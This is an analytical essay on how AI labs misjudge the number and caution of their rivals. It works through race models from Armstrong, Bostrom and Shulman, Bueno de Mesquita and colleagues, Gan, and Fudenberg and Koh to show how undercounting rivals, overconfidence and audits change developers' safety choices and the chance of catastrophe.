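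This reasoning can be sound. Suppose a company will lose 100 if AI takes off and it has built too little, and 40 if AI disappoints and it has built too much. Building more is the better bet if the chance of a takeoff is above 40/140, or about 29%, so the company can choose it without overrating itself or expecting AI to succeed.

The company has neglected its rivals if it estimated the loss at 40 by assuming that only it would be left with spare computers, because its rivals were making the same calculation. If they all have spare computers, none of them can rent them out at a good price, and the loss might be 80. The chance of a takeoff would then have to exceed 80/180, or 44%, to justify building. A company that relied on the loss of 40 and put the chance at 35% would build when it shouldn't.

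But if everyone else builds, a company that holds back may lose its customers and its best researchers, which could raise its loss in a takeoff from 100 to 200. The threshold then returns to 80/280, or 29%, and building is the right choice again.

The argument is weak evidence of competitor neglect. An executive who fears falling behind has acknowledged that the company has rivals, and firms in the BIS's investment contest would make the same argument even if they had made no mistake. The argument also doesn't show whether the company allowed for its rivals' spare capacity. Internal plans would settle that if they gave the price at which the company expected to sell surplus computing power and how much new capacity it expected others to build.

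### "Better us than them"

The founders of several frontier labs cited rivals as a reason to start them. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which led to the founding of OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic on similar grounds. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who don't focus on safety.

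The argument takes competition more seriously than most business plans do, because the whole case for entering rests on what rivals will do otherwise. It needs four claims:

- Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the new lab exists.
- It matters who gets there first, or who is near the front.
- The new lab will be more careful than those it displaces or influences.
- Its entry won't make the others hurry so much that the benefit disappears.

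Overplacement would affect the third claim and response neglect the fourth. Suppose three labs are equally likely to win the race, and each would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it won. A fourth lab enters with a 6% chance of causing a disaster and is as likely to win as the others. The overall risk falls from 10% to 9%. But if the extra competition leads all four to take less care and adds two percentage points to each lab's risk, the overall risk rises to 11%, even though the newcomer is the most careful. If the newcomer has overrated its own care and is as risky as the rest, its entry can't reduce the risk in this way.

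There is some direct evidence of overplacement on safety. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk that he believed OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. No lab had done so by 2021, and none has since, so his timetable was too optimistic. His belief that OpenAI was ahead of other labs is harder to check, because a lab can be the furthest along on a problem that nobody solves. But a group of OpenAI's researchers left to start Anthropic at about the time the three years ran out, evidently thinking they could do better elsewhere.

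The founders of successive labs have each concluded that the existing ones couldn't be trusted with the technology. Musk helped to start OpenAI because he distrusted Google, then founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence. If all of these labs think they are the most careful, and mean the same thing by "careful", all but one are wrong. But they may not mean the same thing. Altman and Musk worried in 2015 about one company controlling the technology, while Anthropic's founders have worried more about models behaving in unintended ways, and the lab that is best on one of these dangers could be the worst on the other.

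Employees also see their own lab's tests, arguments and delayed releases, but mostly just the finished products of other labs. On Moore and Healy's account, this difference in information tends to make staff whose own work is going well rank their lab too high, as people rank themselves too high after an easy quiz. A safety team that keeps finding problems in its own models might make the opposite mistake and suppose that other labs have fewer.

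In a draft announcement of March 2019, OpenAI's founders promised to merge with an organization that shared their values, even at the cost of their investors' returns, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety. The promise could limit the damage if they misjudged which lab was most careful, but it takes effect only if OpenAI's leaders accept that a rival is careful enough. Leaders who overrate their own lab's care, or underrate other labs', will seldom do so.

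Hassabis objected to OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly, though not to the company's existence. He wrote to Musk in January 2016, soon after OpenAI started, that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever told Musk the same day that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI's founders had therefore thought about how others might use their work, but they didn't publicize what they had decided.

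In a milder version of the argument, the careful lab leads by example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that the company's size will help him to influence the industry's direction, according to a profile by Big Technology. For this to work, rivals have to copy Anthropic's precautions. In the example above they hurried instead, though they could do both at once. It also helps if safety is profitable. The subtitle of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* describes Claude as the AI that many companies prefer, and the headline links this to the company's focus on safety. That gives rivals a commercial reason to follow, but it also gives every lab a reason to say that it is the most careful one, whether or not its leaders believe it.

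### Why the surviving statements are a poor sample

Almost all of these statements come from people who had something to gain from them. A founder raising money has to argue that the company can win, but only with the money. Anthropic's deck and Altman's 2020 message might therefore reflect the same opinion adjusted for different readers. Musk wrote his emails during a dispute over control. A prospectus has the opposite bias. Lawyers fill it with warnings about competitors because shareholders can sue a company that has hidden a risk.

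The statements people remember tend to be the ones that were surprising or later looked silly. People quote Altman's "totally hopeless" because DeepSeek made it look silly. If no Chinese lab had caught up, hardly anyone outside India would remember it. Sernau's document spread partly because its view was surprising from inside Google. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting writing he had seen about language models in a while. An executive's prediction in 2023 that five or six labs would stay within a few points of each other would have been about right, but nobody would have repeated it.

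The court case between Musk and OpenAI has released far more private correspondence than any leak, but both sides chose what to publish. OpenAI posted emails in which Musk declared it doomed, and later complained in *The truth Elon left out* that he had cherry-picked lines from Brockman's private journal. The case is about OpenAI's purpose and who was to control it, so many of the exhibits show fear of Google and ambition for power. PC Gamer describes several that show how much the people around Musk worried about Hassabis. Internal forecasts of market share would be more useful here, but neither side had much reason to put them in evidence. The correspondence also comes mostly from one company, and nobody has published anything comparable from Anthropic, Meta or the Chinese labs.

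A better sample would be chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out. Researchers could take every earnings call by Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft since 2022, extract each statement about future position relative to rivals, and have people who don't know the speaker or date turn each into a yes-or-no question. Executives would still be talking to investors, but the sample would also include forecasts that came true.

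### What a survey of lab staff should ask

The most direct evidence would be a survey in which employees of several labs ranked their own lab against the others. No such survey appears to have been published. Polls of AI researchers usually cover when machines will reach some level of ability, rather than how labs compare.

A useful survey would name the measure and the date. For example, it could ask staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for the probability that each developer will have the top model on the Intelligence Index on December 31, 2027, with the answers adding up to 100%. If employees at each lab gave their own lab 45% on average, the five averages would total 225%, and employees of at least some labs would be overplacing their employer. Small payments for accuracy, and anonymity from managers, would discourage people from favoring their employer out of loyalty.

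The survey should test the other errors separately. Asking staff how many developers they expect to be within five points of the leader would reveal undercounting. To test for response neglect, researchers could ask all staff how much they expect rivals to spend on computing, after telling a randomly chosen half to assume that their own lab's computing budget doubles. If both halves gave the same answers, the half told about the doubling would be assuming that rivals don't react.

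On safety, a survey could ask lab staff to estimate figures that outsiders can check, such as how many days each lab gives outside testers before a release, or what share of its researchers work on safety. Asking which lab is the most careful would mostly measure loyalty. If an employee gets the figures right for her own lab but underestimates them for rivals, she has ranked her lab too high because she lacks information, which would be fairly easy to correct.

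People tend to join the lab they already think is best, so the labs' averages could total well over 100% even if working at a lab had no effect on anyone's judgment. Surveying recruits before they start and again a year later would separate this self-selection from the effect of working there. Surveying people who turned down an offer would also help, since Hogarth and Karelaia's simulations show how overconfident a group can look when it contains only those who said yes.

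## How misjudging rivals changes safety in a model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of an AI race that helps to answer whether misjudging rivals makes developers less careful. More competitors usually make the modeled race more dangerous, but the formulas imply that teams unaware of some competitors take more precautions.

### The rules of the race

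In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

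Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while another has a capability of 1.0 and chooses 0.2. Their scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so the less capable team wins, and there is an 80% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the team regards the two as equally bad.

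The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 0.5, a team can make up the largest possible gap in capability by skipping half of its precautions. If µ is 10, skipping all of them makes up only a tenth of that gap.

### How much safety a team gives up

In one version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team that lowers its safety slightly has a better chance of overtaking a rival just ahead of it. That rival would have been about equally careful, so beating it instead of losing to it is worth e × s. But lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster in every case in which the team would have won anyway. The team stops lowering its safety when the expected gain from overtaking a rival equals the expected loss from the added risk.

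In equilibrium, each team's safety is a fixed fraction of its capability, s = kx. A team's score is then (1 − k)x, so giving up a little safety has the same effect as adding 1/(1 − k) times as much capability. With n − 1 rivals to overtake, the gain equals the cost when

e × k × (n − 1) / (1 − k) = 1

which gives

s = x / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions because they are likelier to win and so have more to lose from a disaster. An extra rival makes every team take fewer, because each has one more competitor it might overtake by cutting corners.

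The most capable team always wins, since all of them follow the same rule. The highest of n capabilities averages µn/(n + 1), so the average risk of disaster is

1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

as long as µ is less than en − e + 1, so that nobody reaches complete safety. If µ and e are 2 and 1, the risk is 50% with three teams and 67% with five. These are not forecasts for real AI companies, which would seldom consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They show how the risk changes when the number of teams does.

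More entrants can also reduce the risk in this model. When capability matters a lot (µ = 10), the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only low-capability teams skimp on safety and they are less likely to win against a larger field. The case for limiting entry therefore depends on how far a developer can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

### Five teams that think there are three

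Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows how many others are racing. They didn't calculate what happens when teams are wrong about this, so the figures below for mistaken teams come from an extension of their model.

Suppose five teams are racing, but each believes there are only three. With µ at 2 and e at 1, a team with capability x chooses safety s = x/3 instead of x/5. The most capable team wins, with an average capability of 1.67, so its safety averages 0.56 and the risk of disaster is 44%. The risk would be 67% if all five teams counted correctly, and 50% if there were only three teams and they counted correctly. The risk is lower than in the three-team race because the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of three and so takes more precautions.

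Underestimating the number of teams also reduces the risk when enmity is lower. If e is 0.5, the risk is 25% for three teams that count correctly, 44% for five that count correctly, and 17% for five that believe there are only three.

Competitor neglect therefore has two opposite effects on safety in the model. It can draw in more teams, which raises the risk if they all know about each other. But teams that don't know about their rivals feel less pressure to cut corners, and in this example that effect is larger. Overcounting rivals increases the pressure. If five teams each imagined ten, they would choose s = x/10, and the risk would be 83%. Musk advised Sutskever that it is better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, but this race would be more dangerous if every team followed that advice.

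### When only some teams are mistaken

A team that neglects its rivals may lose to one that doesn't. Suppose only one of the five teams mistakenly believes there are three teams in the race, and its capability is 1. It chooses a safety level of 0.33 instead of 0.20, so it scores 0.67. A rival with a capability of 0.9 that counts correctly chooses 0.18 and scores 0.72. If the other three teams score less than 0.72, the less capable and less careful team wins, with an 82% chance of disaster.

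If the mistaken team had counted correctly, it would have scored 0.80 and won, but it would have been hardly any safer, with an 80% chance of disaster. The mistake therefore makes little difference to safety when it makes the team lose, and a larger difference when the team wins anyway. Over all possible capabilities, the mistake cuts the team's chance of winning from 20% to 9.6%. Compared with a correct count, the average risk of disaster is about 2.5 percentage points higher in the races the team loses because of the mistake, and about 22 points lower in the races it still wins. The overall risk falls slightly, from 66.7% to 64.8%.

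The table shows the results when more of the five teams make the same mistake.

| Teams that believe there are three | Chance of winning for each mistaken team | Chance of winning for each informed team | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | 67% |
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 65% |
| 2 | 12% | 26% | 62% |
| 3 | 14% | 29% | 58% |
| 4 | 17% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 20% | – | 44% |

The informed teams in the table follow the rule for five teams. Knowing about the others' mistake would hardly change their choices, since x/5 is still best for them unless they are capable enough to beat any mistaken team with a higher level of safety than that.

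Neglecting rivals makes the race much safer only if most teams do it, and the teams that don't are more likely to win. If teams raced repeatedly and the losers dropped out, more and more of the remaining teams would be ones that counted their rivals correctly and cut corners on safety as a result. Many of the firms that judged competition worst dropped out of the American telephone industry in this way. Frontier AI could also lose whatever protection neglect provides as the field matures.

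### Overplacement and the other errors

Overplacement has much the same effect as undercounting. Suppose a team with a capability of 1 knows it has four rivals but believes its own capability is 1.5. It thinks it has about a 32% chance of beating them all and chooses a safety level of 0.30. Its score is then 0.70, so it also loses to the informed rival, which scores 0.72. Misjudging its own capability lowers its actual chance of winning from about 6% to under 4%.

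Response neglect can also make a team more careful. If the team correctly puts its capability at 1 but expects all four rivals to take complete precautions, its best choice of safety level is 0.40, twice what it would choose if it foresaw that they would cut corners too. Even then, it gives up more than half of its precautions because it has so much to gain from overtaking four rivals.

Reference group neglect has the same effect when every team shares it. Suppose only people with a capability of at least 1 start a team, so the five teams' capabilities lie between 1 and 2. Teams that understood this would choose s = (x − 1)/5, and the risk would be 83%. If they forgot that their rivals were also self-selected, they would choose s = x/5, and the risk would be 63%.

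### Why confident teams are careful here

All four errors increase caution because a team suffers from its own low safety only if it wins. A losing team never uses its AI. A team that expects to win therefore has more reason to be careful than one that expects to lose.

*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies other contests, in which competitors cannot recover their effort whether they win or lose. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. An overconfident player multiplies its own effort by a number greater than 1 when judging its chances, which has the same effect as underrating its rivals' efforts.

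Santos-Pinto and Sekeris model a contest among n players who overestimate the effect of their own effort by some factor. They find that more overconfidence makes players try harder as long as this factor is less than n − 1. Beyond that point, players are so sure of winning that extra effort seems unnecessary. Suppose five players compete for a prize of 100. If they judge themselves correctly, each spends 16, for a total of 80. If each thinks its effort counts double, each spends about 22, for a total of 111, which is more than the prize. Overconfidence always increases the number of entrants.

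An AI developer pays for chips and engineers even if its model comes second, but a dangerous model does more damage if many people use it. A developer that underrates its rivals might therefore spend too much on building its model and still test it thoroughly before release. But if the rush to build takes time or computing power from its safety team, its safety margin could shrink even though its leaders feel comfortably ahead.

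### Whether developers should know each other's capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues also compare the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows all of them. They conclude that information generally raises the risk and call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off without the knowledge.

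The table applies their formulas to five teams.

| Capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| µ = 10, e = 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger most when capability matters a lot. If teams know only their own capability, the outcome is dangerous only when the winner has low capability, which requires all five teams to be weak. If they know each other's, even two very strong teams cut corners when they see that they are close. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, as in the last row, teams are in more danger if they know only their own capability than if they know everyone's.

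This finding differs from the benefit of competitor neglect because neglectful teams hold false beliefs. Teams that don't know any team's capabilities are aware of their ignorance and judge the odds correctly. Showing them all each other's capabilities would therefore change the race without correcting a mistake, whereas a neglectful team would be corrected if it learned how many rivals it has.

When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in a journal, they added that its results would suggest ways to make AI safer if they also held in more realistic models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) made the model more realistic in one respect in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a study of two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology. In their version, the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to.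 They call the strength of this advantage decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives only 62%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that revealing capabilities can calm a race as well as intensify it. States that learn they are nearly level cut corners to get ahead, while states that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. With enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. In a race that the higher score always wins, public knowledge is more dangerous only if capability matters enough compared with cutting corners, and that threshold depends on enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that states are never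 worse off when neither knows its own capability or its rival's, but real developers always know something about their own capability.

They use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate information might have prevented the rush, because the Americans would have known that they were ahead. Albert Einstein made a similar point about the atomic bomb in 1947, when Newsweek quoted him as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

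These cases show that overrating a rival can make a race more dangerous, but they are weak evidence for the rest of the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the missile build-up had many causes besides a mistaken estimate. States at risk of war may also see a rival's success as far worse than companies would.

For AI, the answer depends partly on what developers believe a lead is worth. Companies in second or third place earn billions of dollars, and the company at the top of public rankings has changed within months, which suggests that the race is not very decisive. If so, developers would act more safely if they knew each other's capabilities. But Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be impossible to catch. Developers who believe this about the next generation of models will act as if the race were highly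 decisive, and learning that a rival is level with them could make them less careful.

The kind of information labs reveal also matters. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that can warn others about a dangerous capability it has found. The warning helps people protect themselves, but it is also evidence that the lab has made progress, so a rival may speed up. Even so, if the lab's only reward for warning others is preventing an accident, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of one, because the lab shares in the damage and won't issue a warning that does more harm than good. This guarantee can fail if someone else pays the lab to report. On the other side of the dispute, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden internal capabilities make it harder for firms to agree tacitly to slow down.

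### Developers who learn late that they are behind

The greatest weakness of using Armstrong and colleagues' model to study competitor neglect is that each team chooses its safety level only once. A team that misjudges its rivals can't learn about them and revise its choice, as AI developers can because competitors release models every few months.

Suppose the team with a capability of 1 plans a safety level of 0.33 because it believes it has two rivals. After completing half of its precautions, it discovers that it has four. To get down to the 0.20 it would have chosen with full information, it has to cut its remaining precautions from 0.167 to 0.033, or by 80%. Its total safety level is the same as if it had known from the start, so the late discovery makes no difference in the model. In practice, the cut would fall on whatever the developer had left until last, which may include testing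 the finished AI system. Those tests can reveal dangers that earlier work missed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the space race. The United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, so President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American program low priority until the launch of Sputnik surprised policymakers in October 1957. He then made the program a priority, and after a failed attempt in December, the country put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958.

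Google may have had a similar experience when ChatGPT came out, as Google was still holding back its own chatbot. If developers react to such surprises by hurrying, neglecting rivals only postpones the pressure to cut corners on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory experiment chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

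The one-shot race also leaves out a harmful kind of response neglect, because each team chooses only once. A developer that shortens its testing may forget that its rivals will shorten theirs in reply and wipe out its advantage. If it foresaw this, it might hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that unfolds over time and calculates how far a firm would go if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. When firms can immediately see each other stop, that is also the furthest that competition between sensible firms can push the technology. Underrating a rival's persistence therefore encourages a firm to go further, whereas underrating the number or ability of rivals made teams in the one-shot race more careful.

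Other simplifications limit how well the model applies to AI companies. A team can speed up only by taking fewer precautions, while a real developer can buy more chips or hire more engineers. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, although real customers may prefer a safer product. The number of teams is fixed, so the model can't show whether competitor neglect caused teams to enter.

Only the winner's safety matters in the model, but many AI developers release systems to the public, and any of those systems could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take less care when the loser's precautions also affect the risk, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. But a developer that neglects its rivals and tests thoroughly would make its own product safer even if it came last.

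A developer that finds itself behind doesn't always rush, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deploying risky technologies. It finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the technology before it is safe only if it catches up with the leader. A weak AI developer that discovered how far behind it was might likewise give up the race instead of cutting its tests. The greater danger would then come from a strong developer that learned of its rivals while it still had time to overtake them.

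## How the number of developers and what they can see of each other affect safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each team chooses only its safety level, and does so once. Four models from 2026 give developers other choices: how to divide a budget between speed and safety, when to release a product, what pace of research to set for several years, or whether to change speed after seeing what a rival has done. None of these models includes competitor neglect, so the effects of neglect described below come from extending them, sometimes with simpler numbers than the originals.

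### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

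A simpler contest shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm has an equal share of the industry's resources, and its chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. If the winner spent 20% of its budget on speed, there is a 20% chance that its AI causes a disaster. A firm gains 100 if it wins safely and loses 100 in a disaster, whichever firm causes it.

| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected result for each firm |
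|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

A firm that moves money from safety to speed increases its chance of winning and reduces its rivals' chances. It also makes its AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the firm wins, which is less likely when it has more competitors. Each additional firm therefore slightly strengthens the incentive to favor speed over safety.

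With more than three firms in this example, each expects to be worse off than if nobody built AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the point where this happens the critical market size. In larger markets, firms keep racing because quitting doesn't protect them from a disaster that someone else causes. With four firms, one that dropped out while the others carried on as before would expect to lose 27 instead of 9. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling deployment as an investment that a firm can time. Under some conditions, firms in the model deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

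The private break-even benchmark for excess entry assumes that a company can avoid losses by staying out. If staying out still leaves it exposed to a rival's disaster, a company may enter expecting a loss even though it has an accurate view of its rivals. An outsider could mistake this for overconfidence.

Undercounting rivals makes the firms in the example safer, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. If four firms each believed they had only one rival, they would spend 20% on speed instead of 27%, and each would break even instead of losing 9.

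Response neglect can do harm, however. Suppose one of three firms could bind itself to cut its spending on speed from 25% of its budget to 20%. Its rivals' best reply would be to cut their own share to 24%, and the first firm would then gain 0.7 and each of the others 4. A firm that overlooked this reply would refuse to bind itself, because it would expect to lose 0.7 on average. The Harris School article describes the same effect in the full model, where a convincing promise to go slower leads competitors to slow down too.

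Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce that risk because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

### Choosing when to release

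Choi and colleagues study two firms that have already built similar AI systems and must decide when to release them. A firm can release its system in the first period, or test it and release it in the second period if the tests find no danger. Early release reveals whether the system is safe, but a firm can withdraw an unsafe system only after it has caused harm. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows. Choi and colleagues focus on cases in which an immediate release loses money on average in the first period.

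Suppose the market is worth 100 per period, and there is a 10% chance that both systems are unsafe. An unsafe release costs 1,000, which the firms split if they release together. Tests find every danger. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods, calculated with Choi and colleagues' formulas.

| Market share that an early firm keeps | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | Both release | What the firms do |
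|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45 | 39.5 | 40.5 | 40 | Both wait |
| 60% | 45 | 44 | 36 | 40 | Both wait or both release |
| 65% | 45 | 48.5 | 31.5 | 40 | Both release |

In the last row, each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and each earns 40 instead of 45. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom because the firms' combined profit would be highest if neither released early. They find that it becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows and as the two systems become more alike. Similar systems are more often both safe, which makes the firms more likely to end up sharing a market.

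The middle row has two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release. Both firms would prefer to wait, but each will release if it expects its rival to, because neither wants to be the only one waiting. A reliable promise by both to wait would be enough to prevent this, because neither would gain by breaking it, whereas in the last row each would.

A firm that didn't know it had a rival would test first in all three cases, since a sole supplier earns 90 by testing first and 80 by releasing at once. Undercounting rivals again encourages caution. Overestimating one's own safety has the opposite effect. A firm that put the chance of danger at 8% instead of 10% would release at once even if it had no rivals.

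Choi and colleagues also describe "insufficient entry", meaning that too few firms release in the first period, not that too few firms exist. It arises when tests are unreliable and the systems are so similar that one firm's release reveals whether the other's is safe. Suppose the chance of danger is 12%, tests miss a fifth of dangers, and an early firm keeps 55% of the market. A firm that releases alone expects to earn 16.4, while its rival learns from the result and expects to earn 39.6. Each therefore waits for the other, and both expect to earn 22.4. If both released early, they would expect to earn 28 each.

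Waiting is "insufficient" here only in terms of the firms' profits. If a disaster would do enough harm to other people, and the two periods matter about equally, society is better off when both firms wait. The firms' habit of letting a rival go first may then protect everyone else, even though it costs the firms money.

### Setting a pace for several years

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how quickly competing labs would pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. It devotes another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but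 it also spends longer at each level.

Labs hurry for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. In the calibration, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning. Second, a catastrophe at one lab would wipe out the value of all three, but a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only the danger to itself.

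Gan compares these forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab accepts it. With N labs, the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. A common rule that maximized the labs' combined value would accept the delay for 0.25 points. The contest drops out because some lab wins the prize however fast they all go, and the rule counts the danger to every lab.

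| Who sets the pace | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed didn't affect who won | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

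The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model. He took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgment. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. He also assumed the number of labs, the size of the prize, the discount rate and a doubling of computing power every six months. The model calculates the 69 months and the 6% from these inputs.

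A research share of 0.06% would eventually allow a lot of capability research, because computing power would grow nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months at the assumed rate. By the end, a lab following the common rule would be using more computing power for capability research than it had in total at the start. The rule works by letting safety research run for years before most of the capability research takes place.

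The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether one removes it before or after the other force, labs' failure to count all the hazard their own research creates. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second accounts for only 39% of the gap. Neither percentage is the correct one, because each force multiplies the effect of the other. Their average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 points. If that chance is below about 12%, no contest of this kind would make labs devote half their computing to capability research.

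One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three. If one lab cut its research share to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. If the lab cut its share only slightly, its rivals would hardly respond, and if the prize were smaller, they would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a commitment by one firm.

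Undercounting rivals slows the race in this model as well. If three labs each believed they had only one rival, they would behave like two labs and spend 11% on capability research, lowering the chance of catastrophe to 53%. But that calculation also assumes each lab attributes half the industry's hazard to itself instead of a third. If the danger from a lab's own work doesn't depend on the number of other labs, undercounting rivals would lower its share spent on capability research only to about 35%.

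### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention how fast companies develop AI.

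Gan concludes that audits will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could make labs take more care at a given speed. If they led every lab to raise the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if labs didn't respond to the lower danger by putting 75% of their computing into capability research instead of 50%. With the same share devoted to safety, a common rule would bring the risk down to 4%.

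The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the assumption that the accord doesn't limit research spending. That is a fair reading of the text, but audits could slow releases if customers or insurers refused to use a model that had failed one. Gan's model leaves out the auditing process and the labs' revenue from customers, so it can't show how strong that pressure would be. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could eventually produce a limit on speed, though the accord doesn't require one.

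### Slowing down while watching a rival

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they ask when two firms would slow down without an agreement.

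Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. The firms "pace" if they both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

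If the danger is low, each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so pacing can't last. If the danger is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Firms keep pacing because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will notice and race too. This threat deters a firm only if the other would find out soon enough.

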